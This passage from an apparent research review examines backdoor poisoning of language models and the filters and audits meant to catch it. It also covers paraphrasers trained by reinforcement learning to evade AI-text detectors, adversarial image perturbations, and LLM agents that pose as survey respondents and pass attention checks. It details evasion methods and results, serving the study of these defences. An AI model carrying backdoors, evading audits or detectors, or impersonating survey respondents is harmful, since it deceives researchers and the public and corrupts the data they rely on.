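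CVDD's result is far better than chance, since flagging 2% of the examples at random would catch about 2% of the poison. But CVDD would still leave about 60 poisoned examples in the data, and 50 were enough to more than triple the leakage. The test also used a threshold matched to the true share of poison, which a company would not know. *TraceGuard* (2026) proposes a filter for image–text data that sets the amount to remove based on how well several rankings of the examples agree.

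A simpler check, counting repeated instructions, might have exposed the attack. The DATE detector, applied to instructions, reached a TPR of 40%, but only 2% of its flags were correct. Furukawa and Oprea had removed duplicate texts before running the detectors, so these figures imply that the 100 poisoned examples contained only about five different instructions, each repeated about 20 times. An adversary could evade a check for repeats by rewording the instructions.

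### Scoring gradients instead of text

If poison looks normal as text, a defender can examine what it would do to the model. Zhao, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *GradSentry*, compute the gradient for each training example, which is the change in the model's weights that training on that example alone would call for. They use only the weights of the final layer, which turns the model's internal state into scores for the next word. This gradient is a large matrix, and its singular values $\sigma_1,\sigma_2,\dots$ measure how strongly it acts in different directions. From the 16 largest, the filter computes a normalised entropy:

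$$s=-\frac{1}{\log 16}\sum_{j=1}^{16}p_j\log p_j,\qquad p_j=\frac{\sigma_j}{\sum_{l=1}^{16}\sigma_l}$$

The score is near 0 if one direction dominates and 1 if all 16 are equally strong. Zhao and colleagues expect backdoor examples to score high because the model must learn both its normal task and the response to the trigger from them. The filter sets its threshold at the low point between the two peaks in the score distribution, or at 0.7 if there are no clear peaks. It scores each example separately, so similar poisoned examples cannot lower each other's scores the way they could with the k-NN detector.

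The filter caught every poisoned example in 16 combinations of four datasets and four kinds of trigger, and the attack success rate fell to zero from between 50% and 99.5%. It still caught all of them when the share of poisoned examples varied from 1% to 90%. But on WebQA, a set of questions from web searches, more than 40% of the examples it removed were clean. When WebQA contained no poison, the filter still removed about 11% of the examples, compared with less than 1% on the other three datasets.

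All four attacks planted the same conspicuous text, an invitation to click on a malicious link. In an adaptive test, an attacker who knew about the filter padded the requests with ordinary text and put part of the correct answer before the planted text. The filter again caught every poisoned example. Zhao and colleagues take this as evidence that the gradient pattern is intrinsic to backdoors, but the attacker never changed the planted text, which probably caused the pattern. Elsewhere they limit their claim to this type of attack. They did not test an attacker who directly minimises the filter's score while keeping the backdoor effective, which would be the equivalent of Koh and colleagues' constrained attacks. Another useful test would be poison like that in *Phantom Transfer*, where the answers contain no planted text.

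### Auditing the trained model

A filter's detection rate is thus a poor guide to how well it protects a model, because protection depends on how much effect the poison still has once the adversary has made it look normal. The effect remained large for the linear classifiers of Koh and colleagues and the photographs of Geiping and colleagues, because the filters measured properties that the adversary could change without weakening the attack much. A defender can instead examine the model after training to test for the effect directly.

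Sun, Nita-Rotaru and Oprea (2026), in *Localize-and-Detect*, audit language models whose poison makes them insert particular content, such as a name, whenever they perform a certain task. The auditor does not see the training data, but can query both the fine-tuned model and the original model it came from. The audit has two stages:

1. It compares the two models' probabilities for the next word on 141 candidate tasks and selects the three tasks where they differ most.
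2. It samples 90 responses per task from each model and looks for words or phrases that the original model never uses there. If one appears in at least 60% of the fine-tuned model's responses, the audit reports poisoning.

Comparing the probabilities is not enough by itself, because harmless fine-tuning changes them too. The second stage comes close to measuring the attack's success directly. Sun and colleagues define the attack success rate (ASR) as the share of responses that contain the planted content, and they count an attack as successful if its ASR is at least 60%. An adversary who plants a single new word therefore cannot both succeed by this definition and stay below the detection threshold on the same responses.

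In the main test, 53 of 108 poisoned models met this definition of success. The audit identified the right task for 45 of those 53, and for 56 of all 108. It also flagged one of 30 clean models. Two of the successful attacks it missed planted the word "Birds" in verses, where the original model already used it often.

Sun and colleagues then tested attackers who knew the audit looks for repeated phrases. These attackers expressed the planted content in several ways that shared no words, and in some versions surrounded it with phrases typical of the original model. Across 12 models, ASR fell by a median of 55.6 percentage points. Only two attacks still reached 60%, and the audit caught both. The second stage still detected seven of the 12 models, including five in which the attack no longer counted as successful.

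The authors warn that this does not prove resistance to such attackers. Ten of the 12 attacks had become too weak to count as successful, so only two could have shown a successful evasion. Two of the six original settings had already been unsuccessful before the changes. The planted content was also always a name, which has few natural alternatives. A message that can be worded in many ways might lose less of its effect. In an earlier experiment, attackers who knew less about the audit rotated between five aliases for the planted content. Two of the three resulting models kept an ASR of at least 60%, and one of those passed the audit because no single alias appeared often enough.

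The audit also depends on its list of tasks. When Sun and colleagues removed the poisoned task from the list, the audit declared 100 of the 108 poisoned models clean. Draganov and colleagues found a similar weakness in questioning their own models directly. A language model judging the answers found something wrong in every test of a model with a constant preference for Reagan, compared with 30% of tests of an unpoisoned model. But questioning did much worse when the preference appeared only after a trigger, because the auditor would have to guess the trigger first.

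## Generators trained against a detector

Researchers have tuned small, openly available language models to evade detectors. The resulting text got past the detectors used in training and often past others, though success against those others varied widely. The text usually lost meaning or variety. For images, most of the available figures concern a different attack, which alters finished pictures instead of tuning the generator.

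### The score as a training signal

An adversary who can query a detector can write many versions of a text and keep one that passes. Training the generator against the detector makes it write such versions by default. The usual method is reinforcement learning, with a higher reward for a lower detector score. The generator writes several versions of each text, and training raises the probability of those whose reward is above the group's average. This needs only the detector's scores, so black-box access is enough.

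A second term usually protects the text. If the generator rewrites an AI-generated text $x$ as $y$, the adversary maximises something like

$$\mathbb{E}\bigl[\,1-D(y)+\lambda\,S(x,y)\,\bigr]$$

where $D(y)$ is the detector's estimate that $y$ is AI-generated, $S(x,y)$ measures how similar the two texts are in meaning, and $\lambda$ sets how much that similarity counts.

In *StealthRL*, Ranganath and Ramesh (2026) trained a paraphrasing model with a reward of this form, using two detectors at once. In *Team DArgk at the 2026 ELOQUENT lab*, Tommasel and Rodriguez (2026) describe their entry to a competition in which models write texts from prompts and detectors unknown to the entrants evaluate them. Their reward included a penalty for drifting too far from the original model, but no term for meaning. In *STYLESHIELD*, Zheng (2026) trained the StyleShield model on 436,000 pairs of Chinese texts,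 each a human text and an AI rewrite of it. The model learned to turn the rewrite back into the human text, with a detector's score as an additional training signal.

Such safeguards are necessary because bad text often passes detectors, so an evasion rate means little without a measure of whether the text is still fluent and faithful to its source. When Tommasel and Rodriguez retrained their whole model without the penalty, its output degenerated into repeated tokens. When Zheng removed the component that gives StyleShield information about the source text's content, 99.9% of the outputs passed the detector used in training. But their similarity to the source fell from 0.93 to 0.73, and their perplexity, a measure of unpredictability, rose from 21 to 133, compared with an average of 16.5 for human texts.

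### Familiar and unfamiliar text detectors

Ranganath and Ramesh tested their paraphraser on about 14,700 AI-generated texts and four detectors. Two of the detectors had supplied the reward during its training: a RoBERTa classifier trained on GPT-2 output, and Fast-DetectGPT, which checks whether a text's wording is unusually probable under a language model. The other two, Binoculars and a classifier released with the MAGE benchmark, were not used in training. The texts also came from MAGE. The table gives the TPR at an FPR of 1%, with AUROCs in the last column.

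| Detector | Used in training | No attack | Ordinary paraphrase | StealthRL | AUROC, before and after StealthRL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa | Yes | 20.3% | 11.1% | 0.2% | 0.806, 0.691 |
| Fast-DetectGPT | Yes | 38.8% | 14.8% | 0.2% | 0.661, 0.089 |
| Binoculars | No | 36.7% | 15.8% | 0.2% | 0.705, 0.055 |
| MAGE | No | 84.3% | 72.0% | 8.9% | 0.983, 0.891 |

The average TPR fell from 45.0% to 2.4%, and two repeat runs gave almost the same result. The paper reports this as an attack success rate (ASR) of 97.6%, counting any AI-generated text that the detector does not flag as a success. But 55% of the unaltered texts were already successes by that definition, because three of the four detectors did poorly on this benchmark from the start.

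The MAGE classifier is the more informative case because it worked well before the attack. It also held up best, with an AUROC of 0.891, because it still scored most paraphrases as more suspicious than most human texts. But at a strict threshold, which only 1% of human texts exceed, it missed more than nine in ten paraphrases. At an FPR of 5%, it caught 27.2% of the paraphrases, compared with 93.4% of the unaltered texts.

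The other unfamiliar detector, Binoculars, failed in a different way. Its final AUROC was 0.055. Ranganath and Ramesh describe this score, and that of Fast-DetectGPT, as close to random chance, but 0.055 is about as far from chance as the MAGE classifier's original score, in the wrong direction. Binoculars nearly always rated the paraphrases as more human than human writing. Reversing its score would give an AUROC of 0.945, which by Sadasivan and colleagues' bound requires a total variation distance of at least 0.66 between the paraphrases and human texts. The paraphraser had moved its output into a region that these detectors accept, without learning to reproduce human writing.

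That region fairly clearly consists of less predictable text. Both detectors flag text that is too predictable, and the paraphrases had an average perplexity of 149, compared with 27 for the originals. A detector that also flagged unusually unpredictable text, as the typicality test does for images, might have caught many of them. But it would also have flagged some unusual human writing, and an adversary could train a new paraphraser against it.

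Tommasel and Rodriguez had no access to the competition's detectors, so they trained a surrogate modelled on one of the previous year's best classifiers. The surrogate accepted one of 66 texts from the original model and 65 of 66 from the retrained one. The retrained model's result depended on retries, with the program generating up to ten versions of each text and stopping at the first that the surrogate clearly accepted. With only one attempt per text, 39 of 66 passed.

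In the competition, their two entries came sixth and seventh, in the middle of the field. The ranking does not show what share of their texts passed, which could still have been high, but nearly perfect evasion of one surrogate was evidently not enough to beat the other entries. Tommasel and Rodriguez conclude that the model had partly learned to exploit their surrogate rather than features that detectors share.

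StyleShield appears to transfer much better. At its strongest setting, 94.6% of its outputs passed the detector used in training, and at least 99% passed each of three others. Zheng takes this as a sign of genuine shifts in the distribution of the text, but a simpler explanation is that the other three detectors were easier to pass. At a milder setting, 52.6% of outputs passed the training detector, while 92.5% to 98.8% passed the others. One of the three accepted 84.9% of AI-generated texts after synonym substitution alone, and another was an earlier version of the training detector. All four detectors used a fixed threshold of 0.5 instead of one set for a particular FPR, so the rates are hard to compare with those of Ranganath and Ramesh.

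### What the detector's signal adds

Zheng also trained a version of StyleShield without the detector's score. Its evasion rate was slightly lower at the strongest setting (92.4% instead of 94.6%) but higher at the next setting down (89.4% instead of 79.7%). Its quality was consistently worse, with perplexity rising from about 21 to 26 and similarity to the source falling slightly. Zheng suggests that the score helped the model find style changes that were enough to pass the detector while distorting the content less.

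The experiment does not show how well a generator would do without a detector's help, because the same detector had selected the training pairs. Zheng kept a pair only if the detector scored the human text below 0.1 and the AI text above 0.9, so its scores shaped the training of both versions of StyleShield. The test texts came from the same filtered collection, which also explains why the detector made no errors on the unaltered ones. A less selective collection would have included some human texts that look machine-written and some AI texts that already pass as human.

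An adversary who has access to the detector while writing can aim for a particular score. Many services report what percentage of a document is AI-generated. Zheng took 50 long documents with an average score of 98.7% and rewrote the most suspicious passages first, checking the score after each step. The final averages were within 1.4 percentage points of targets from 10% to 60%. Reaching 10% required rewriting 89% of the text. Zheng says that most of each document remained untouched, but the paper's figures support this only for targets of 50% and above. Zheng argues that percentage scores should therefore not count as evidence in any consequential decision. The experiment shows that someone with access to a detector can manipulate its score, but it did not measure the score's accuracy on unmanipulated documents.

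### What the text loses

Ranganath and Ramesh compared several ways of evading the same four detectors. A language model estimated the probability that the original text implies the rewritten text, and the probability that the rewritten text implies the original. Mutual entailment in the table is the lower of the two. Another language model rated quality from 1 to 5.

| Method | Average TPR at 1% FPR | Mutual entailment | Judged quality |
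|---|---|---|---|
| No change | 45.0% | 0.991 | – |
| Ordinary paraphrase | 28.4% | 0.967 | 3.78 |
| Several paraphrases, one chosen with a detector's help | 21.7% | 0.965 | 3.77 |
| AuthorMist, trained against one detector | 20.3% | 0.829 | 3.15 |
| StealthRL, trained against two detectors | 2.4% | 0.316 | 2.51 |
| Lookalike letters | 3.4% | 0.847 | 1.97 |

The methods that preserved meaning well left about a fifth or more of the texts detectable. StealthRL left almost none detectable, but its entailment score of 0.316 suggests that many of its paraphrases added, dropped or changed something. The embedding similarity between originals and paraphrases was still 0.901, but this is a poor independent check because training had rewarded it. The paper counts a paraphrase as successful even if its meaning changed, so the share that both evaded detection and kept the original meaning is probably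 well below 97.6%.

A paraphrase that changes facts is good enough for someone producing spam or website filler, but not for a student handing in a chemistry report. The student could check each paraphrase and ask for another if it is wrong, but that takes time and some knowledge of the subject.

The table does not show whether adding a second detector in training caused the difference between 20.3% and 2.4%, because AuthorMist is a separate system with a different model and different training.

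The competition entry's texts shrank from 551 to 374 words on average, with easier sentences and a less varied vocabulary. The proportion of distinct words fell from 0.478 to 0.414, and the real loss of variety was larger because shorter texts normally have a higher proportion. Repeated word pairs rose from 14% to 22%. With a stronger penalty for drifting from the original model, repetition still rose, to 36%, and evasion of the surrogate fell to 80.3%. The reward did not measure meaning or style, so the model could adopt any kind of writing that evaded the surrogate, and plain, somewhat repetitive prose was apparently the easiest to find.

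StyleShield is the only one of the three with human ratings. Four native Chinese speakers rated 100 of its texts on a scale of 1 to 5. Going from the second-strongest to the strongest setting raised the score for seeming human from 3.54 to 3.96 but lowered the score for preserving content from 4.08 to 3.68. The raters assessed only StyleShield's outputs, so there is no comparison score for texts written by humans.

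### Altering finished images

The RAID-Images benchmark, from Eddoubi, Ricker and colleagues' paper *RAID*, tests image detectors on pictures already altered to defeat other detectors. A program uses the internals of seven surrogate detectors to compute small pixel changes that raise their average error, without retraining any generator. It also alters real photographs so that they look generated to detectors.

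Five recent detectors that played no part in building the benchmark did much worse on the altered images. The columns give AUROCs for three limits on how far any colour value may change:

| Detector | Unaltered | 8/255 | 16/255 | 32/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIDE | 0.78 | 0.66 | 0.60 | 0.50 |
| Effort | 0.70 | 0.55 | 0.56 | 0.48 |
| DDD | 0.89 | 0.71 | 0.67 | 0.57 |
| OmniAID | 0.78 | 0.29 | 0.15 | 0.09 |
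| DDA | 0.93 | 0.52 | 0.34 | 0.16 |

Eddoubi and colleagues report an "attack success rate" of 20.0% to 81.1% for these detectors at the middle limit and 30.7% to 87.9% at the largest. They use the term to mean the relative fall in AUROC, not the share of images that passed. AIDE's AUROC dropped from 0.78 to 0.50 at the largest limit, so it ranked images no better than chance, yet the attack's "success rate" was only about 35%. A rate of 100% would mean that the detector ranked every real image as more suspicious than every generated one.

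Because both real and generated images were altered, the AUROCs also overstate what an adversary gains by altering only generated ones. They apply when someone wants both to pass off generated images as real and to discredit real ones.

The changes are visible, and Eddoubi and colleagues explicitly avoid calling them imperceptible. On a standard index of structural similarity, where 1 means identical, the altered images averaged 0.85 at the smallest limit, 0.63 at the middle one and 0.47 at the largest. Loss of quality alone does not explain the damage to the detectors. When each of the seven surrogates was left out of the attack in turn, computed changes lowered the left-out surrogate's AUROC by 65% to 87% on average, depending on the limit, while random noise within the same limits lowered it by only 10% to 16%.

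How well an attack transferred depended mainly on how closely the detectors were related. At the middle limit, changes computed against one CLIP-based detector lowered the AUROC of other CLIP-based detectors by at least 77.6%, but lowered the AUROC of two conventional convolutional networks by at most 5.5%. Attacking several kinds of detector together removed most of the protection that unrelated detectors had. When each surrogate was tested against an attack built on the other six, its AUROC was between 0.02 and 0.36.

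The five outside detectors in the table generally did better than that, and four simple classifiers built on pretrained vision networks did better still, at 0.65 to 0.75. They may have had less in common with the surrogates. These scores don't show that the detectors are robust, because the benchmark's images are fixed and nobody designed them to fool these detectors. When Eddoubi and colleagues attacked each of the seven surrogates directly, none kept an AUROC above 0.05. They therefore conclude that failing the benchmark shows a detector is not robust, but passing it doesn't rule out weaknesses.

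Ordinary image handling weakens the attack somewhat. Moderate JPEG compression reduced the relative fall for the CLIP-based surrogates from 86.5–97.6% to 45.2–67.2%. An adversary who expected compression could allow for it when computing the changes, but the changes would probably transfer less well. In a small trial with two commercial services, one recognised 66% of 50 generated images before the changes and none afterwards. The other's recognition rate fell from 60% to 44%.

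### Training detectors on their own failures

A defender can use the same loop to improve a detector. In *Where Detectors Fail*, Cao, Tu and colleagues (2026) use a detector's score to steer Stable Diffusion towards images that the detector accepts as real. A penalty keeps each image close to what the unmodified generator would have made from the same prompt. They then retrain the detector on these images and its earlier training data. Like SimLBR, their method, PROBE, aims to tighten the boundary around photographs, but it gets its difficult examples from a generator instead of by blending embeddings.

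PROBE raised the average balanced accuracy (the mean of the accuracies on real and generated images) over seven benchmarks from 63.5% to 78.1% for a ResNet-50 network, and from 87.4% to 93.9% for a stronger detector based on DINOv2. More data was not the main reason, since adding ordinary Stable Diffusion images raised the ResNet-50 detector's accuracy on five of the benchmarks by 4.6 points, compared with 13.1 for PROBE. The realism penalty also helped; without it, accuracy over all seven benchmarks was 74.7%.

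These gains may be slightly overstated, because Cao and colleagues checked accuracy on all the datasets after each pass through the training data and used it to decide when to stop training. The improvement was also uneven. The ResNet-50 version remained at or below 50% on images from BigGAN, DALL·E 2 and Adobe Firefly. BigGAN's images leave a grid-like pattern that the steered generator never produced, so the retrained detector had no similar examples to learn from.

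*SPARED* (Bao, Guo and colleagues, 2026) trains the attacker and the detector in alternation. The attacker is an image editor that receives a real photograph and an instruction. The detector is a multimodal language model that gives a verdict with reasons. The editor earns a reward only if a separate model confirms that the edit follows the instruction and the detector then misjudges either the edited photograph or the original. The detector trains on both pictures, which differ only by the edit, so it cannot rely on differences in subject or file format.

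On the main benchmark, the detector's accuracy rose from 69.6% to 79.5%. The first 2.5 points came from a round with an untrained editor, and the other 7.4 came from two rounds with a trained one. Continuing to train on the first round's images brought at most 2.2 of those 7.4 points, despite a larger training budget, and fresh photographs from the untrained editor brought at most 1.6.

The check on the editor was essential. Without it, the editor made smaller changes and followed the instruction less often, and its pictures got past the detector slightly more often. Training a detector on these barely edited pictures lowered its accuracy from 72.1% to 66.7%. It correctly identified only 38% of real photographs, presumably because it had learned that almost untouched photographs can be fake.

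Even the final version wrongly flagged about 30% of real photographs on this benchmark, while catching 89% of the fakes. If 1% of incoming images were fake, only about 3% of its flags would be correct.

Neither study shows that the hardened detector is harder to evade on purpose. Cao and colleagues steered the generator against the retrained detector in two further rounds, which added 1.3 and 0.7 points of accuracy, but they report accuracy on existing benchmarks, not how many of the new images got past the detector. Bao and colleagues trained editors against the first two versions of their detector but not the final one. Hosseini and colleagues retrained a detector 25 times and it still failed against new attacks, which is a reason for caution. PROBE and SPARED give detectors much richer information, so they may do better, but this would have to be tested.

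Cao and colleagues mention RealGen, which rewards an image generator with detector scores to make its pictures more photorealistic. A developer who uses this method only to get better pictures may unintentionally produce ones that detectors miss.

### Access and computation

The attacks differ considerably in what the adversary must have:

| Work | Access needed | Reported scale |
|---|---|---|
| Ranganath and Ramesh | Scores of two detectors during training, none afterwards | A small language model, 10,000 AI-generated texts |
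| Tommasel and Rodriguez | A surrogate trained on public competition data | A small language model |
| Zheng | Scores of one detector, also used to select the data | About 6,100 GPU-hours |
| Eddoubi and colleagues | Internals of seven surrogates, none of the target | 8 GPU-hours for the attack |
| Cao and colleagues | Internals of the defender's own detector | 31 to 58 GPU-hours, including retraining the detector |

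None of these methods requires a large company's resources, although the 128 graphics processors that Zheng used for two days are beyond most individuals. Most of the computation goes into training. Once someone releases a trained paraphraser, others need only run it once per text, without contacting any detector, so a detection service cannot rely on spotting suspicious queries. Limiting access to scores would make it harder to train against that particular service, but Binoculars and the MAGE classifier lost most of their ability to catch AI text even though neither supplied scores for training.

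Most of the defender's compute goes into generating images. Cao and colleagues needed 25 GPU-hours to produce 20,000 difficult images for the smaller detector, and generating the same number of ordinary images would have taken about 20.

### Anomaly detectors among the targets

Nearly all the detectors in these experiments were classifiers trained on both genuine and synthetic examples. They include the RoBERTa and MAGE classifiers, the surrogate in the competition, all four of Zheng's detectors and the image detectors in RAID-Images. Fast-DetectGPT and Binoculars come closest to anomaly detection because they compute a fixed statistic from language models and need no labelled examples. Neither is strictly a one-class detector, and no experiment here trained a generator against one.

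Both of these statistics had their rankings almost completely reversed under StealthRL and did worse than the trained classifiers. That is only weak evidence that trained classifiers are generally more robust, because the MAGE classifier was tested on the benchmark it came with, and the RoBERTa classifier caught as few paraphrases at an FPR of 1% as the two statistics did.

How well a one-class detector would resist such a generator probably depends on whether it models machine-written or human text. Zeng and colleagues' detector, which models machine-written text, would give a generator more ways to evade it than one fitted tightly to human writing. But if a human-text detector also accepted regions containing no human writing, a generator rewarded for low anomaly scores would move into them.

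Some anomaly detectors have not been tested because the attack used to create RAID-Images needs to compute gradients through them. This rules out scores that change in abrupt steps, such as Forte's counts of neighbouring images. Training on scores alone, as in StealthRL, does not require gradients through the detector, so an adversary could use it against these detectors too.

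## Fake survey respondents and signals beyond the content

An answer to an online survey may be a single click or a ten-word sentence, and a language model can easily produce either. So survey researchers also look at how respondents behave, which devices and accounts they use, and how their answers relate to one another.

### Checks made for careless people

Many online surveys recruit people who answer surveys for small payments. They may come from a managed panel, such as those of Prolific and CloudResearch, or from Amazon's marketplace for small tasks, Mechanical Turk (MTurk). The usual checks look for respondents who don't read the questions:

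- Attention checks give an instruction, such as to choose "somewhat agree".
- Logic puzzles and comprehension questions have one right answer, which follows from the text on the page.
- Consistency checks ask about the same thing twice in different forms.
- Timing checks flag people who finish too fast to have read the survey.
- Trap questions offer a claim that is almost certainly false, such as having visited the moon.

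A newer check, the reverse shibboleth, is a task that a language model can do and most people cannot, such as quoting the US Constitution exactly, so a correct answer suggests that a model produced it.

Older content checks accept any respondent who answers sensibly, so a capable model passes them. CloudResearch's *AI-Agent Detection in Survey Research* (2025) compared about 500 surveys completed by AI agents with about 500 completed by people. The agents passed all four attention checks 91.6% of the time, compared with 88.4% for the people.

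Timing does no better against people who get help from a chatbot. In *A Penny for Your Prompts*, Xu and Malkin (2026) logged survey participants' copying, pasting and typing. Those who had apparently used a chatbot took a median of about ten minutes, compared with six for the rest, although the difference was not statistically significant. They did worse on a comprehension question (67% correct, compared with 91%), perhaps because they used the chatbot only for written answers and clicked through the rest. A comprehension question can still catch people who do this, but not an agent that reads every question.

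### Westwood's synthetic respondent

Westwood (2025), in *The Potential Existential Threat of Large Language Models to Online Survey Research*, built such an agent from OpenAI's o4-mini. A prompt of about 500 words gave it a persona, with traits such as age, income, education and home state, and told it to stay consistent with its earlier answers and imitate human limitations. Westwood did not train the model against the checks or tell it how to answer particular questions. He tested 300 personas on 20 attention checks from the research literature. The agent made ten errors in 6,000 trials, a pass rate of 99.8%.

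The press release's figure of about 43,000 evidently refers to the paper's total of 43,800 evaluations across 139 questions. Most of those questions asked about topics like rent, children and politics, and were not checks. The 99.8% figure applies only to the 6,000 trials.

The agent also never made an impossible claim, and it declined 97.7% of the reverse shibboleths. The second result is weaker evidence, because Westwood had adjusted the prompt on those questions before freezing it for the other tests. Some of the agent's answers still suggested that it wasn't human. For example, it correctly identified 74.8% of US state capitals, which Westwood calls unrealistically high for a typical person.

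The program can also simulate mouse movements, reading times and typing errors, but Westwood switched that part off to save time and took the answers directly from the model. His pass rate therefore doesn't show whether the program can get past checks on behaviour.

### How few answers can change a poll

Westwood then analyzed seven national polls from the last week of the 2024 US presidential campaign, which had an average of 1,599 respondents. Adding 10 to 52 fake respondents to a poll would have changed which candidate was ahead. These numbers are small mainly because the race was close. In a poll of 1,600 people, a one-point lead is 16 people, so 17 added supporters of the trailing candidate would reverse it. In the seven polls, putting the trailing candidate ahead by more than the margin of error would have taken 55 to 97 fake respondents.

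Even 52 fake respondents make up only about 3% of such a sample, which is too few for pooling responses to help much. Each one can also copy the answers of a real supporter.

Fake respondents can also distort experiments without being told to. Westwood repeated a study of whether people are more willing to support a military strike against a non-democracy than against a democracy. The agent guessed the hypothesis in over 84% of trials, and its answers showed an effect 22 percentage points larger than in the original study. Agents like this one would exaggerate effects, whereas careless respondents mostly add noise that hides them.

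### What the test left out

Rothschild, Barari and colleagues (2026), in *Reply to Westwood*, object that completing one survey is much easier than staying on a panel undetected. Companies such as Prolific and CloudResearch keep a lasting identity for each participant, verify devices, track behaviour across surveys and look for anomalies across all their participants. Westwood tested none of these checks. Gordon, in *The right safeguards can protect public opinion polls from AI pollution*, adds that Westwood's study never compared the agent with human respondents, a limitation Westwood acknowledges.

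Rothschild and colleagues also complain that Westwood withheld his code. According to his paper, he published the code that generates the answers but withheld the scripts that submit them. Withholding the scripts is a reasonable precaution, but outsiders would need them to test his agent against a panel's defences.

Several of the critics have a commercial interest. Andrew Gordon, a co-author of the reply, works for Prolific, and Rothschild used to advise the company. Leib Litman co-founded CloudResearch and makes a similar argument in the Association for Psychological Science's *The Biggest Threat to Online Data Collection Is Humans, Not Bots*. These interests matter less for the objection, since anyone can check in Westwood's paper what he tested, than for the companies' claims about how well their own defences work.

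### Mouse movements and browsers

*Authenticity checks* (Gordon, 2026) reports Prolific's comparison of seven checks. The company recruited 125 people with high approval ratings and ran five AI agents 25 times each. Its engineers had built one of the agents to avoid detection.

| Check | Agents caught (TPR) | People wrongly flagged (FPR) |
|---|---|---|
| Attention checks | 32% | 14% |
| Consistency checks | 30% | 15% |
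| Reverse shibboleths | 47% | 31% |
| Visual illusions | 100% | 29% |
| Google's reCAPTCHA score | 96% | 7% |
| Mouse tracking | 94% | 4% |
| Prolific's own check | 100% | 0% |

The checks on answers did badly, except for the visual illusions, which caught every agent but also flagged more than a quarter of human respondents. Mouse tracking worked because people made about 85 movements per page, while most agents made only 6 to 10. Prolific's own check looks for signs of an automated browser.

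A perfect score on this test is weaker evidence than it seems. With no false alarms among 125 people, the true false positive rate could still be as high as 2.4%. At that rate, if 1% of respondents were agents, fewer than a third of the flagged respondents would be agents. The 125 agent runs also came from only five agents, so they provide little evidence about how well the test would detect others.

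In *The Bot Olympics* (2026), CloudResearch claims similar success in its own test, catching every agent and flagging under 1% of people. It fitted a statistical model to behaviour such as typing rhythm and mouse paths, but the white paper does not specify whether the test used different sessions from those used to fit the model. The company also concedes that developers could remove the telltale behaviour of current agents within months, so it offers $50,000 to anyone whose agent gets past its detectors, with a team at MIT as judge. This challenge is a better test than running commercial agents that nobody designed to evade detection.

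In *Of Bots and Men*, Link, Özüdoğru and colleagues tried to detect agents from their reaction times and accuracy in a task where participants read sentences by repeatedly choosing which of two words could come next. A one-class SVM trained only on human data caught every agent, but only 35% of its flags were correct. Adding a classifier trained on both people and agents removed the false alarms. The researchers then told the agent to imitate people on every measure the detectors used, and the classifier still caught 90% of its attempts. Reading times depend on word length and frequency in ways that are hard to copy, though an adversary who did more than give the agent verbal instructions might do better.

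### Reading a respondent's answers together

A respondent's answers can also reveal more together than separately. Wang, Mamaev and Leckie (2026), in *Towards Detecting AI-Assisted Responses in Online Surveys*, took three surveys from before 2020 and had agents imitate individual respondents, using a description of each person's style and habits. Existing text detectors scored each answer, and the scores were then averaged. With the best detector in each setting, the average AUROC was only 0.61.

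Wang and colleagues instead measured four things about each respondent: the length of the shortest answer, how much answer lengths varied, how closely answers matched their questions, and how many optional questions the respondent answered. In a survey of doctoral students, for example, the agents' shortest answers typically had six words and the students' two. The anomaly score for respondent $r$ is

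$$s(r)=\max_c\; d_c\,\frac{c(r)-m_c}{a_c}$$

where $c(r)$ is the respondent's value on measure $c$. The median $m_c$ and the typical deviation from it, $a_c$, come from just five responses known to be human. The sign $d_c$ is $+1$ if agents tend to have higher values and $-1$ if they tend to have lower ones. Taking the maximum means that an agent has to look normal on all four measures to pass.

The average AUROC rose to 0.75. At a false positive rate of 5%, the method caught 28% of the agents, compared with 12% for the best text detectors. When the prompt told the agents to skip some questions and keep answers short, the AUROC fell to 0.66. These measures work better than judging single answers, but an adversary who knows about them can easily fake them.

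Comparing respondents with each other can expose a different kind of fraud. In Xu and Malkin's basic survey, 41% of MTurk participants had internet addresses closely related to another participant's, and nobody on Prolific did. No single response would have shown this. (Shared addresses are not proof of fraud, since people in one household or university may have them too.)

### Possible and common

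Westwood showed that an agent can complete a survey convincingly, but did not show that many do. *AI Agent Prevalence and Data Quality Across Multiple Online Sample Providers*, a 2026 study that Prolific funded and Gordon led, tried to measure how common this is. According to Retraction Watch's *Are AI chatbots infiltrating online survey data?*, Prolific's check flagged fewer than 1% of about 4,800 responses from 12 companies and about 16% of 400 responses from a thirteenth, MTurk. The study's abstract instead describes 13 groups of respondents from ten platforms and gives a range of 11% to 16% for MTurk.

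The flagged responses looked like they came from old-fashioned scripted bots, with poor consistency and comprehension. When the researchers ran three AI chatbots through the same survey, the chatbots did better than people on nearly every measure. The study therefore found hardly any agents of the kind Westwood built, either because there were few of them or because the check missed them.

The share of responses flagged cannot settle this by itself, because it depends on the detector as well as on the true share of agents, $\pi$:

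$$\text{share flagged}=\pi\cdot\mathrm{TPR}+(1-\pi)\cdot\mathrm{FPR}$$

If 10% of respondents were agents and the detector caught one in 20 of them with no false alarms, it would flag only 0.5% of responses. Prolific's earlier test makes such a low detection rate unlikely for agents like the five it tried, but not for an agent built to evade the check. Westwood, who declined to join the study, told Retraction Watch that outsiders cannot verify its claims because Prolific has not given them access to the check. Gordon has publicly invited him to test his agent against the check, which would be more informative than either side's arguments.

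Other tests give higher figures. In *Estimating the threat of AI-agent responding across online survey platforms* (2026), Zhang, Walatka and colleagues found that between 6% and 41% of participants on seven platforms failed their AI tests, compared with 2.4% of people tested in person. The Association for Psychological Science's article gives 6% for Prolific, 10% for CloudResearch and 40% for MTurk. A 6% failure rate implies that about 4% of participants were agents if the tests catch every agent, and nearly 8% if they catch only half. But people tested in person are probably more attentive, so some online failures may come from careless humans.

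Survey respondents who look like bots can be real people. Litman's team invited suspicious MTurk respondents to video interviews and found people living abroad, many of whom spoke little English. When shown pictures of objects such as an eggplant, 96% of the problematic respondents used the Indian English name. Chatbot use by real participants is a separate and apparently more common problem. Xu and Malkin flagged 8% of 50 Prolific participants and 84% of 49 MTurk participants for it, but they had no independent record of who had used a chatbot.

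### Signals that cost money to fake

Westwood estimates that an agent can complete a survey for about five cents and earn $1.50. But CloudResearch requires a government identity document and a matching selfie to open an account, so an agent would need a stolen identity or someone else's account. Gordon argues that fraud therefore doesn't pay on a well-run panel, where each person gets one account and anyone caught is permanently excluded.

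A rough calculation supports him, within limits. Suppose an account costs $50, each survey earns $1.45 after costs, and the platform closes the account the first time it detects an agent. If the chance of detection is 5% per survey, the agent completes 19 paid surveys on average and earns about $28, which is less than the account cost. A TPR of 5% is enough to make the fraud unprofitable in this case, even though it would be nearly useless for cleaning a single survey.

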